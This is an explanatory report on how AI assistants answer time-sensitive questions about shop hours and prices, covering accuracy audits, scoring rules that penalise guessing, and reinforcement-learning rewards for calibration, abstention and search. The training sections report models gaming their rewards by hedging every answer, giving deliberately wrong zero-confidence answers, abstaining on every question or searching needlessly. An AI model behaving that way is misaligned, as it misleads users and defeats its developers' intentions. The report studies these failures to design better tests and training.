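A more recent test had a much better result. RecoRadar sells software that checks how businesses appear in AI answers. On 11 November 2026, which is Veterans Day in the United States, it asked which museum in Kansas City was open that day. RecoRadar's *Thanksgiving hours* (2026) reports the answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and two of Google's search features, AI Mode and AI Overviews. All five named the National WWI Museum and Memorial first and correctly gave its hours as 9:00 to 17:00, although it usually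 opens at 10:00. ChatGPT and AI Mode cited the museum's own page for the holiday.

RecoRadar's software marked these correct answers as different from the museum's hours because it compared them with the regular hours in the museum's Google profile. An auditor who trusted that check would have reported five correct answers as errors.

One question about one museum can't show that assistants generally handle holidays well. The question also mentioned the holiday, which gave the assistants an obvious reason to check, while a request for a two-day itinerary doesn't. Phukan and colleagues found a similar difference between direct and indirect questions. That difference may explain part of the contrast between the two tests, and a year of progress may explain some of the rest.

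Assistants can also report closures that aren't happening. In early November 2026, customers began asking the owners of Esin, a restaurant in Danville, California, why it was closing, although it wasn't. Novinky.cz's *AI asistent tvrdil, že restaurace končí. Majitel si nápravu sjednal sám* (2026) traces the false report to Gemini. Errors like this lose a business customers who never learn that the answer was wrong.

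### Business details and what "unconfirmed" means

In August 2026, the research firm Empirank published an audit of the claims a search-enabled OpenAI system made about businesses it recommended. The firm started with 3,000 businesses, kept those that the system recommended in reply to local questions, and dropped nine because it couldn't be sure which business the reply referred to. That left 182. AI agents then checked 1,257 factual claims against the available evidence. In *1 in 9 businesses OpenAI recommended carried a wrong claim, audit finds*, Rijo (2026) reports that 749 claims were confirmed, 479 were unsupported, 24 were wrong and 5 were ambiguous.

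The error rate depends heavily on how many of the 479 claims that the evidence neither confirmed nor contradicted were true. It would be 1.9% if all of them were true and 40% if all were false. If they were wrong as often as the claims that the evidence settled, the rate would be about 3%. That may be too optimistic, because a model has less information to draw on when little is online, but many unsupported claims may well be true. For example, the agents could confirm only 5 of 26 claims about accreditation, mostly because they found no page that documented it.

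Empirank puts unsupported claims in their own category, which is the right choice for measuring accuracy. Unless the assistant had a source that the auditors missed, it should have hedged these claims or left them out. Stating one as plain fact is a failure to signal uncertainty even if the claim is true, because the user can't see that nothing supports it.

The agents classified no claim as outdated. There may have been no outdated claims, or the method may have missed them. If a directory still lists a café's old hours, and both the assistant and the checking agent rely on it, the agent will confirm the outdated hours.

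The 24 errors made up 1.9% of the claims but affected 20 of the 182 businesses, or 11%. An auditor that checks more claims per business is more likely to find at least one error. Searchable, a vendor that tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity on 165 London businesses, reported that 93% had at least one basic fact wrong or missing. According to Search Engine Journal's *AI Answers About Your Locations Are Often Wrong*, Searchable asked 13,365 questions, or 81 per business, and compared the answers with official company records and profiles.

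The table shows what error rate per item would produce each headline if errors fell at random.

| Test | Headline figure | Items checked | Error rate per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirank | 11% of businesses had a wrong claim | About 7 claims per business | 1.9% (measured) |
| Searchable, London businesses | 93% had a fact wrong or missing | 81 questions per business | About 3% (estimated) |
| SEO Travel | 52% of itineraries had a visit outside opening hours | Perhaps 12 visits per itinerary | About 6% (estimated) |

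Errors usually cluster because several assistants may repeat the same wrong fact about one business. The true rates behind the last two headlines could therefore be higher, but they could hardly be near 93% or 52%. In a second Searchable test, with more than 72,000 questions about British high-street retailers, one answer in 16 was wrong. The error rate was 4% for ChatGPT, 5% for Gemini and 10% for Perplexity. Search Engine Journal doesn't report whether search was on in either test.

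WebMax Canada (2026) found fewer errors, although it sells web design and AI visibility services and so had no obvious incentive to report high accuracy. In August 2026 it tested assistants on 16 Canadian businesses, using an answer key prepared beforehand. It reports that Claude was 100% accurate on the fields it answered, ChatGPT 99.2% and Gemini 96.9%. The fields included location, telephone number and services, but not hours or prices, which change more often.

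The assistants differed more when public sources disagreed. Seven of the 16 businesses had known conflicts, such as two different addresses. ChatGPT scored 6.5 out of 7 (92.9%) for noticing or preserving these conflicts, Claude 4.5 (64.3%) and Gemini 2 (28.6%). The ranking is tentative because there were only seven cases. Still, an assistant can score 97% on facts and seldom tell the user that its sources disagree.

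### Warnings, dates and citations

WebMax's conflict score is the closest these audits come to measuring how assistants express doubt. The published accounts of the tests by BeSeenByAI, Product.ai, SEO Travel, Empirank, Searchable and RecoRadar don't report how often the assistants warned users or dated their answers. An audit that extracts only the price will treat "$49 a month as of 2024, but check the current price" and "$49 a month" as the same answer.

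There is a little evidence on how often assistants decline to answer. Seer Interactive's *AI Declined to Answer Prompts About Our Brand 31% of the Time* describes a test in May and June 2026 in which the marketing agency asked six models about itself. The models were mostly right when they answered. But in an earlier test of AI search tools on news, Columbia Journalism Review found that every tool except Microsoft's Copilot was more likely to give a wrong answer than to acknowledge its limits.

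The audits recorded citations more often. In BeSeenByAI's test, 34% of answers didn't cite the company's own site, and review and comparison sites made up roughly a quarter of the outside citations. In Empirank's audit, recommendations for 170 of the 182 businesses had a citation. The agents confirmed 59.9% of the claims in recommendations with a citation and 53.4% in those without. However, only 12 businesses were in the group without citations, and a link may support only one of a recommendation's claims.

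The type of source may matter more. The agents confirmed 75.2% of claims that rested only on a business's own material, compared with 57.5% of those that rested only on third parties. But businesses describe themselves favourably, and agents that accept a business's own pages as evidence will tend to confirm what it wrote.

### Assistants that telephone the business

When no web page is current, shop staff may be the best live source. By November 2025, American users could search for a product "near me" and have Google call local shops to check that it was in stock (Google, 2025). On 16 November 2026, Google added calling to Ask Maps, the Gemini question-answering feature in Google Maps. It can telephone or book online for beauty, pet care, car repair and home repair, for now only in the United States (Steele, 2026, *Google Maps expands Ask Maps with itineraries, list search, and appointment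 booking*). Gemini's release notes of 17 November, which RecoRadar quotes, describe calls to several shops at once.

*Gemini Can Now Make Phone Calls for You, Canada Has to Wait* (Blake, 2026) describes how Gemini's calls worked when Google began to release them in September. A user might ask Gemini to find out whether a shop has an item or how late it is open. Gemini shows the number it will call and the information it will share, and calls only after the user approves. It starts the call by telling the business that it is an AI, that it is recording, and whom it is calling for. The user can follow a live transcript or take over the call, and gets a summary afterwards. The full transcript and recording stay in the call history.

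An answer that Google gets by calling a shop has an exact date, which most web pages lack, and the user can check the summary against the recording. The answer can still be wrong, because the employee may not have looked at the shelf or the listed number may be out of date. If nobody answers, the shop may be closed or just busy. Google hasn't published how often the calls produce a correct answer. Its page about a related feature, which asks local businesses about prices, gives only the general notice "AI responses may include mistakes".

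A call also takes someone else's time. Suppose the assistant is 60% sure that an item is in stock, a call would raise that to 95%, and a wasted trip takes the user 40 minutes. The call saves the user 14 minutes on average and takes perhaps two minutes of an employee's time, so it is worthwhile. But if 50 people ask on the same afternoon and the assistant calls for each of them, employees would be on the phone for 100 minutes. Reusing answers would prevent most of that. If an item's stock status lasts ten hours on average, the rule for when to fetch a fact again gives an interval of 10 hours × 2/40, or half an hour, so one call could serve everyone who asks within that time.

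Google calls businesses at users' request and also to check opening hours, which could help users who never request a call. It limits repeated calls for the same information and avoids calling late at night. Businesses can opt out of Gemini's calls, and calls to confirm product details aren't available in five American states. Gemini could call only American numbers at its September launch, so it couldn't have called the ropeway on Miyajima, in Japan.

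### Who should fix the errors

Ben Pines, a co-founder of BeSeenByAI, told The News International that businesses should fix wrong prices themselves. He said that using the wrong sources is part of how language models work, and that businesses can't wait for AI companies to change that. His company sells help with this, but his argument has some merit. A café knows its new closing time before anyone else, and it can put the time on a readable page at little cost. The Kansas City museum's dated holiday page shows how well this can work.

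But businesses can't fix errors they don't know about. According to Search Engine Journal, the main consumer assistants generally don't alert a business when they give wrong information about one of its locations. Esin's owner learned of the problem from customers and had to arrange the correction himself. A business also can't stop an assistant from confusing it with a namesake. *AI assistants confuse one in 20 companies with an entirely different business* (2026), a press release from LLM Listed, reports that this is fairly common and also announces a new service to protect companies from it.

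When a company deliberately keeps its prices private, its pages contain no error to correct. An assistant should tell users that the company doesn't publish prices and that they should ask for a quote, but only the developer can ensure this. Developers may feel less pressure to act than businesses feel to correct their pages. Hendriksz, in *When AI shares incorrect information, 58 percent of shoppers blame the brand*, reports that most shoppers hold the brand responsible for an AI's mistake.

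A sensible approach would make businesses and AI companies each responsible for the errors whose causes they control. Businesses should keep their pages and listings current and readable, while AI companies should stop their assistants from stating prices without a source, confusing one company with another, or hiding conflicts between sources. AI companies could also give businesses a quick way to report errors, since a business wrongly reported as closed loses money every day until the error is fixed.

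The law is clearer when the mistake comes from a company's own chatbot. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes a February 2024 ruling in which British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held Air Canada liable for what its chatbot told a customer. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the chatbot told him that he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days, but the airline had no such policy. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, which tribunal member Christopher Rivers called "a remarkable submission".

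The tribunal's small-claims decisions don't bind other courts, but a shop that puts a chatbot on its website would be unwise to assume it can disown the prices the chatbot gives. The ruling doesn't settle who is liable when ChatGPT or Gemini misstates the prices of a shop that had no part in the answer.

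## How to measure the behaviour

Most audits of deployed assistants count right and wrong answers. These counts can't show whether an assistant handles time-sensitive facts well, partly because the answer key goes out of date. Suppose a tester's key gives 16:30 for the last ropeway departure and the operator then changes the timetable. Until the tester corrects the key, an assistant that looks up the new time loses a point and one that repeats the old time gains a point.

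An accuracy score gives zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so an unsure model can only gain by guessing. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

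An accuracy score doesn't separate lucky answers from informed ones, and it doesn't penalise needless searches that lead to right answers. *FreshLLMs* points out that *Succession* won the Emmy for best drama in 2020 and again at the latest ceremony before the paper appeared. A model trained in 2021 could therefore name the latest winner without knowing about that ceremony.

### Keeping the answer key current

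*FreshLLMs* introduced FreshQA in 2023, a set of fixed questions with answers updated by hand. Each question had a date for its next review. *FreshLLMs* promised regular updates and advised testers to use the newest version soon after its release. To keep the work manageable, the set left out questions whose answers were likely to change more than once a week, which rules out most questions about tickets, stock and petrol prices.

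FreshQA's grading gave little credit for caution. Only a definite answer could earn a point, so GPT-4 got nothing for the 60% of fast-changing questions it refused to answer. Under the stricter of two grading modes, an answer with a warning that it might be out of date counted only if the fact had clearly not changed. A model that gave an old answer and dated it honestly therefore scored the same as one that presented it as current.

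Newer tests automate the updating, some by adding new questions. *LiveSearchBench* (2025) draws them from recent edits to public data, and *LiveNewsBench* draws them from recent news. New questions are unlikely to be in the training data. But *LiveNewsBench* deliberately uses questions whose answers won't change, so it tests whether a model can find a new fact, not whether it notices that an old one has changed.

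Another method keeps the question fixed and recomputes the answer. *LiveSearch* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) stores each financial question with a small program that gets the answer from a professional data service, and reruns every program daily. A question might ask for a share's closing price on the most recent trading day, so its wording never needs to change. Of 109 questions tracked from 14 to 16 September 2026, 76 had a new answer at least once. An assistant that repeated the previous day's answers would have got 66 questions wrong on the second day and 68 on the third. Four answers from the first day were wrong on the second and right again on the third, so a stale answer can be marked correct by chance even when the answer key is current.

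The study also shows why testers should ask each question more than once. DeepSeek V4 Pro got 57 of 85 questions right on 14 September and 57 right again on 16 September, but 11 of its correct answers had become wrong and 11 of its wrong answers had become correct. Six of the 11 questions it newly got wrong had the same correct answer on both dates, so a changed fact can't explain those errors.

*LiveSearch* would be a good basis for a test of prices, but it can't show whether an assistant can tell when to search. It instructs models to rely on their tools and not on memory, and Wang and colleagues offer an optional filter that keeps only questions a model fails without tools. Both choices are useful for testing search skills, but a test of when to search also needs questions that a model can answer from memory, so that needless searches can be detected.

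### Repeating a test on old pages

If the web changes between two tests, a tester can't tell whether the second model did better or just found better pages. One solution is to restrict the search tool to a chosen date.

Date filters in ordinary search engines are too unreliable to keep later information out of a test. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives three reasons: websites update pages without changing the publication date, sidebars and comments show newer information, and search engines often lack a record of when a page first appeared. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) checked Google's filter on 393 forecasting questions. For 71% of them, at least one page contained major information from after the chosen date, and for 41%, at least one page directly revealed the answer. Such pages improved a model's Brier score from 0.24 to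 0.10, making it look like a much better forecaster than it was.

*ForecastGym* (2026) notes that filtering by date also drops undated pages, even those that existed at the time. *ForecastGym* instead runs its searches on the day of the question, saves the results and replays them later. This also preserves the search engine's ranking.

Saved pages would suit a test of opening hours well. A tester could save a café's page every month and later give an assistant either the current copy or last year's. The tester would know which copy the assistant read and both closing times, which makes it much easier to tell stale answers from other errors. An answer that matches the old time is probably stale, and one that matches neither is some other error. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026), a study of AI search services, called an answer stale only if it failed to match the page while a control answer matched.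 Anthropic's service reported when it had fetched each page. The other three didn't, and the researchers couldn't confidently tell their stale answers from wrong ones.

### A score that rewards honesty

To stop rewarding guesses, a test can take away points for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed choosing a confidence threshold t, stating it in the question, and scoring each response as follows:

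- 1 for a right answer
- 0 for "I don't know"
- −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer

If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns on average:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering has a higher expected score than abstaining, which scores zero, when p(1 − t) is greater than (1 − p)t. Multiplying out gives p − pt > t − pt, which simplifies to p > t. Answering therefore raises the expected score only when the model's confidence is above the threshold, provided that its confidence is accurate.

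For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. A model that is 80% likely to be right gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 70% likely to be right loses 0.2. (The 2025 paper misprints this penalty as 2, which belongs to a threshold of two-thirds. The 2026 paper has the correct figure.)

Earlier versions of the SAT also penalised wrong answers. The proposal's main addition is to tell the model how it will be scored, so that it can decide how careful to be. When Kalai and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA in 2026, GPT-5's average score with a penalty of 1 rose from 0.05 to 0.18. With stated scoring equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all scored below zero, which is worse than if they had never answered.

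For time-sensitive facts, p should be the chance that the answer is right today. In the earlier example, accounting for age lowered confidence from 0.9 to 0.67. With a penalty of 3, a model that ignores age would estimate an average gain of 0.6 points from answering, but it would actually lose 0.32 on average.

The proposal doesn't cover searching, but a tester can extend it by subtracting a small charge, s, for each look-up. With a penalty of 3, a right answer is worth 4 points more than a wrong one. If a looked-up answer has a chance q of being right, searching is better than answering from memory when:

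(q − p) × 4 > s

This is the earlier rule for look-ups, in points instead of minutes. The deduction for a search, s, should reflect how long the search takes compared with the time an error wastes. For the café, a search takes 12 seconds, which is 2% of the ten minutes that a wrong answer wastes, so s is 2% of 4 points, or 0.08. If q is 0.95, the assistant should search whenever p is below 0.93. For the ropeway, where an error wastes 100 minutes, s would be 0.008.

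### What AA-Omniscience can and can't show

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, sets the penalty for a wrong answer at 1 in its AA-Omniscience test, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 0.5. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) explains that the models have no tools and are told that it is better to abstain than to be wrong. The current version has 3,000 private questions, each asked once, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

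The test also measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know. The firm calls this the hallucination rate and calculates it by dividing the number of wrong answers by the number of responses that weren't fully right, including partly right answers and abstentions. Rates vary widely among current models. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. The lowest rates listed in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* are 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon.

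A low rate isn't enough on its own, since a model that declines every question has a rate of zero. In the original test, such a model would have come fourth out of 36 on the overall score.

Changing the penalty for wrong answers can also reverse a ranking. Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% of the questions right and had a net score (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong) of 46, so it got about 22% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and guessing rate of 11% imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. Fable is ahead on accuracy alone, but Carbon is ahead on net score. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, Carbon would score about 45 and Fable close to zero, although Fable might guess less if the question stated that penalty.

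These figures don't measure how well a model handles facts that change, because the questions are about settled facts. Fewer than 2% of the original questions concerned information that first became available in 2025. Gemini 4 Argon's 4% is good evidence that it seldom makes up an answer when it has none. But a model that learned a café's old closing time has an answer and may state it confidently, so it could do very well on AA-Omniscience and still send people to the café after it has closed.

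The test also can't show whether a model asks which branch the user means, because its makers revised or removed ambiguous questions. It gives the model no tools, so it can't measure how well the model decides when to search. Jackson and colleagues argue that poor calibration leads to both needless and missed tool calls, which is plausible for facts a model never learned.

### A test for hours and prices

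The following test combines these methods, and its results are invented. The tester first groups the questions by volatility, for instance with the classes from Piryani and colleagues' RecencyQA. A simple version has stable facts, such as a museum's address, and changing facts, such as a café's closing time or the price of petrol. About half the changing facts should have changed since the model's cutoff, so that an assistant can't do well by doubting everything, as it can in *BlindToChange*. Many questions, such as "When is the last ropeway down?", should have no time word.

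The tester also names the place in some questions, indicates it only earlier in the conversation for others, and gives no clue in the rest. When there is no clue, the tester counts how often the assistant assumes a place without saying so.

The tester builds the answer key by checking each fact on the day of the test, by telephone if necessary, and also records the previous value. The tester then asks the assistant each question in three separate conversations, one with no tool, one with a tool that returns pages saved that day, and one with a tool that returns older pages showing their real dates. If the assistant answers correctly with the same-day pages but wrongly with the older ones, the mistake resembles what Mansoor and colleagues call a stale error, where a stored answer is wrong but a fresh look-up would have been right.

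The tester scores six things:

- Accuracy is the share of questions the assistant answers correctly for the day of the test.
- Calibration compares its average stated confidence with the share of its answers that are right. A fuller report would add the Brier score, which *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) also uses in training.
- Useful warnings are the share of answers about changing facts, given without a current source, that tell the user they may be out of date.
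- Needless warnings are the share of all other answers that carry such a warning.
- Missed searches are the share of changing facts for which the assistant doesn't search.
- Needless searches are the share of stable facts it searches for although it gets them right without a tool.

The warning and search scores depend on what the assistant had reason to doubt, not on whether its answer was right. An assistant that gives last year's petrol price without searching has missed a search, even if the price is the same today.

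The table gives invented results for one assistant on 100 stable and 100 changing facts, all with the place named. The last row uses a penalty of 3 and a charge of 0.08 for each of the 95 look-ups the assistant made with either tool.

| Score | No tool | Working tool | Outdated tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right / wrong / declined, out of 200 | 130 / 45 / 25 | 170 / 22 / 8 | 138 / 52 / 10 |
| Accuracy on changing facts | 40% | 75% | 43% |
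| Confidence minus share right, changing facts | 30 points | 12 points | 43 points |
| Useful warnings | 40% | 25% | 25% |
| Needless warnings | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Missed searches | Not applicable | 30% | 30% |
| Needless searches | Not applicable | 20% | 20% |
| Points per 100 questions | −2.5 | 48.2 | −12.8 |

With the working tool, the assistant got 85% of all questions right, but only 75% of the 100 about changing facts. It was right on 63 of the 70 changing facts it searched for and only 12 of the 30 it didn't. If it had searched for all 100 with the same success, its accuracy on them would have been 90%.

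In the last column, the assistant found old pages and usually presented their contents as current, with more confidence than it had in its own memory. More searching wouldn't fix this. The assistant needs to read the dates on pages and warn the user when a page is old. Without a tool, it would have scored higher by declining every question, although a user might still prefer some of its dated answers to no answer.

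The penalty score deducts 3 points for a wrong closing time whether or not the assistant told the user to check it. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their three outcomes leave out answers such as "I would guess". A tester could deduct fewer points for a wrong answer that came with a warning, but would have to decide how many fewer. Reporting warnings separately avoids that choice.

Warnings are also harder to grade than closing times, which a program can check against an answer key. When Ahmed and colleagues had two people label 200 model answers as current, superseded or unclear, the two initially agreed on only 76% of the answers. An automatic judge later matched the labels they settled on for 185 of the 200. A tester who uses such a judge for warnings should have people check a sample of its grades.

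The test also needs many questions. With 100 questions about changing facts, an accuracy of 75% has a margin of error of about 8 points, so a second assistant that scored 80% might be no better. Splitting those 100 questions by type of place and how quickly the facts change would leave too few in each group to compare.

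## How to train the behaviour

Developers can also use scores like these to train an assistant. In reinforcement learning, a model answers each question, a program gives each answer a score (the reward), and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The model learns whatever earns reward, which may not be what the developer intended. If warnings never lower the reward, for example, it can learn to put one on every answer.

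Most of the studies below use a version called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several attempts at the same question, typically four to eight.
2. A program gives each attempt a reward.
3. The algorithm compares each reward with the group's average.
4. It adjusts the model to make above-average attempts more likely and below-average ones less likely.

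### Stating calibrated confidence

The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. As *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out, nothing in this reward discourages a confident error. *Beyond Binary Rewards* introduced a method called RLCR, in which the model states a confidence q with its answer and loses the Brier score for that answer. A right answer then earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one earns −q². If the model's real chance of being right is p, its average reward is:

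p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = p² − (q − p)²

Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right about a café's closing time. It earns 0.36 on average if it states a confidence of 0.6, but only 0.27 if it states 0.9, because overstating its confidence by 0.3 lowers the average by 0.3², or 0.09. Under the usual reward, it would earn 0.6 on average whatever confidence it stated. The model also gains nothing by deliberately giving a wrong answer, because stating an accurate confidence p earns p² on average, which is largest for the answer most likely to be right.

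The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, on 20,000 questions that came with paragraphs of text. For two-thirds of the questions, they had removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer them.

| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | Calibration error on six unfamiliar tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| The same, with an instruction to analyse its uncertainty | 62.3% | 0.34 | 0.39 |
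| The same, with a separate classifier to judge its answers | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

A model that is right 63% of the time and always claims certainty has a calibration error of 0.37, so the model in the first row probably did claim certainty every time. RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on familiar questions, but did less to separate right answers from wrong ones. Its AUROC was 0.69, slightly below the 0.72 that the researchers got from the first model's own output probabilities. Its calibration error of 0.21 on unfamiliar tests is also a concern, since questions about shops are very different from the training questions.

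Giving the calibration term too much weight can encourage wrong answers. If a developer doubles the weight, an honest model earns p(2p − 1) on average, which is negative when p is below 0.5. The model can then do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of zero, which earns 0. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this on a 3-billion-parameter model. On questions like those above, the model trained with the doubled weight got 53% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones right, compared with 63% and 21% when training rewarded only right answers. On one set of mathematics problems accuracy fell almost to zero, while on another it barely changed. Models trained on such rewards sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

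Even with the original weight, the two goals can conflict. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that RLCR lowered accuracy on a hard mathematics contest from 40.0% to 32.8%. However, the contest has only 30 problems, and accuracy fell by an average of about one percentage point across five tests. Their method rewards the text of the answer only for correctness and the stated confidence only for calibration. It scored 41.6% on the contest. Its average calibration error across the five tests was 0.13, about the same as RLCR's 0.14.

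### Abstaining

Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *When Silence Is Golden*, trained models to answer "No Answer" when a document doesn't contain the answer for the date in the question. One test question was who the actress Anna Karina's spouse was from 1966 to 1967. GPT-4o named Pierre Fabre, but the right response was "No Answer". An assistant faces a similar problem when the timetable it has doesn't cover the day the user asks about.

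The training had two stages. First, OpenAI's o1 wrote step-by-step solutions, and the researchers kept those that reached the right answer: 2,119 for the easy questions and 1,045 for the hard ones. The models learned to imitate these. The researchers then applied GRPO with the following rewards, plus 0.5 for using the required format:

- up to 2 for answering an answerable question, depending on how closely the wording matches the answer key
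- 1 for "No Answer" to an unanswerable question
- 0 for "No Answer" to an answerable question, or for any other answer to an unanswerable one

This reward favours answering. A model that always finds the answer when there is one should abstain only when it thinks the question is more than two-thirds likely to be unanswerable. A wrong answer also scores no lower than a needless abstention, unlike under the penalty score for tests.

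| Model | Training | Exact matches, easy | Exact matches, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Both stages | 32.5% | 25.3% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Both stages | 43.4% | 35.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Imitating the answer key only | 3.7% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4o | None | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| o4-mini | None | 44.1% | 37.1% |

The 1.5-billion-parameter model beat GPT-4o, but o4-mini did slightly better without special training. Only the two smallest models received reinforcement learning, so the results don't show how much a larger one would gain. The 7-billion-parameter model's very low scores are partly due to the strict measure, since its answers overlapped with the answer key more after training than before.

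Abstention improved much less than these scores suggest. On the easy set, the trained 1.5B model abstained on only 123 of the 322 unanswerable questions. It also abstained on 228 of the 2,544 answerable ones, so about two in three of its abstentions were on answerable questions. Those abstentions lost it at most 228 correct answers, since it might have got some of the questions wrong anyway.

Unanswerable questions made up 12.4% of the training set. When the researchers raised the share to 50%, the model abstained on every test question because of how the reward worked. At that share, a model that can't tell which questions are answerable earns an average reward of 0.5 by always abstaining. Always answering earns more only if its answers to the answerable questions earn more than 1 on average.

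The skill also failed to transfer to a general reading test with 1,531 unanswerable questions. Before training, the 1.5B model abstained on 1,266 of them, though it also abstained on most of the answerable ones. After training on the easy set, it abstained on only 11 of the unanswerable questions. Because every training question came with a document, the study didn't test whether a model can learn to treat a memorized closing time as possibly out of date.

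### Searching when needed

A reward that counts only right answers doesn't penalize needless searches. *SAAS* (Tang, Yang et al., 2026) trained a model with such a reward, and by the 50th training step the model was searching on nearly every question. By the end of training, about half of its searches came after it had enough evidence. When each search carried a fixed penalty instead, the model stopped making searches it needed, and training collapsed around step 250.

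*ProMMSearchAgent* (2026), on an agent that answers questions about images, reports that a penalty for using tools can on its own produce a "tool-shy" model, while a bonus for any search made the agent search almost every time. The penalty cut the reward by 10% if the agent used a tool. If a search gives the right answer 95% of the time, searching still gets a higher average reward unless memory is right more than about 86% of the time. But a model early in training uses search badly. If its searches succeed only half the time, answering from memory gets a higher average reward whenever memory is right more than 45% of the time, and a model that stops searching gets no practice at it.

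Tang and colleagues' solution is to charge only for searches the model doesn't need:

1. Reward only right answers until accuracy stops improving, so that the model learns to search well.
2. Have the model attempt each question several times with search and several times without it.
3. If at least two attempts without search are right, label the question "no search" and charge for every search.
4. If no attempt without search is right but some with search are, charge only for searches beyond the fewest that produced a right answer.
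5. In all other cases, charge nothing.

The penalty applies only to attempts with a fully correct answer. The labels change as the model improves, and setting them permanently before training lowered the smaller model's accuracy from 45.8% to 42.8%.

Compared with HiPRAG, an earlier method that also penalises unnecessary searches, the 3-billion-parameter model made 40% fewer searches (1.13 per question instead of 1.89), and its accuracy rose from 43.6% to 45.8%. The 7-billion-parameter model made 56% fewer (0.97 instead of 2.19), but its accuracy fell from 49.8% to 48.7%. It still searched on 46% of the questions it could answer from memory, while HiPRAG searched on all of them.

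The larger model searches less, which saves the user about 15 seconds at 12 seconds per search, but its chance of error is 1.1 percentage points higher. That extra risk adds an average of about 7 seconds for the café, where a mistake wastes ten minutes, and 66 seconds for the ropeway, where a mistake wastes 100 minutes. The time saved is worth the risk for the café but not for the ropeway, so a developer who wants one model to handle both should lower the penalty for searching when an error would do more harm.

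Other methods reward different things, and some would suit closing times badly:

- *LightSearcher* (2025) also charges for extra searches only when the model can answer from memory.
- *AdaSearch* (2025) has the model first state whether its own knowledge is sufficient. Its instructions don't mention today's date, so a model that is sure of an old closing time would probably say yes.
- *KbSD* (2026) also trains the model to handle conflicts between its memory and the pages it finds, which an assistant needs when a search returns an old timetable.
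- *LexiHorizon* (2026) pays for more searching, with a bonus of up to 15% for 30 tool calls, provided that the answer earns some reward. This may help with difficult research, but it would pay an assistant to keep searching after it had found the café's hours.
- *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a reward for answers that match the retrieved text, meant to stop guessing from memory. An answer of 17:30 copied from the ropeway's 2013 guide would earn it in full.

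Tang and colleagues didn't test facts that change over time. They used fixed answer keys and a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, so a model could lose reward for giving a newer answer it had learned.

### Wording the result

A well-calibrated number helps users only if the assistant's wording conveys it. *Beyond Binary Rewards* describes a 2024 method by Stengel-Eskin and colleagues that trains wording with two models, a speaker and a listener. The speaker's reward depends on how much confidence the listener infers from its reply. A developer could apply the idea to closing times as follows:

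1. The speaker writes several replies with different wording.
2. The listener, which doesn't know the right answer, estimates how likely each reply is to be right.
3. A program compares each estimate with the truth.
4. Training favours replies that lead the listener to trust right answers and doubt wrong ones.

The reliance rates from *Relying on the Unreliable* illustrate how such a reward would work. Suppose the answer has a 67% chance of being right and the penalty is the squared difference between that chance and the share of readers who rely on the reply. The penalty is then almost zero for "I'm fairly sure it's" (68% reliance), 0.08 for "I am certain it's" (96%) and 0.40 for "I'm not sure, maybe it's" (4%).

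The listener model may respond to the wrong features. If longer explanations made it more confident in an answer, as they do with people, the speaker would learn to pad its replies. The listener's estimate also doesn't measure whether a reply tells the user what to do next, so a developer would need a separate reward for giving the date of the information and a place to check it.

A single level of confidence is also too coarse for a long reply. Tan and colleagues describe a 2026 method by Zhang and colleagues that attaches a confidence level to each sentence and scores it separately. An assistant trained this way could state a museum's address plainly and hedge only its opening hours.

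Developers can easily cause over-hedging by accident. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3, and a warning cancels that loss but always subtracts h points. If p is the probability that the answer is right, a warning raises the expected score whenever 3(1 − p) is greater than h. If h is zero, the model should warn about everything it isn't completely certain of. If h is 0.3, it should warn only when p is below 0.9, and if h is 3 or more, it should never warn. The developer should set h by weighing how much a needless warning bothers users against how much harm an unmarked error does.

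### When training labels expire

Time-sensitive facts cause a problem that a better reward formula can't solve. The scoring program uses the answer key available during training, but people use the model for months or years afterwards. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that RLCR's guarantee of calibration assumes the true distribution of the data and can weaken when that distribution shifts, as it is certain to do for closing times and prices.

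If a fact lasts two years on average and the model has a 90% chance of being right about it when training ends, the earlier formula gives a 43% chance 18 months later. The table shows the average RLCR reward when the model states each percentage as its confidence.

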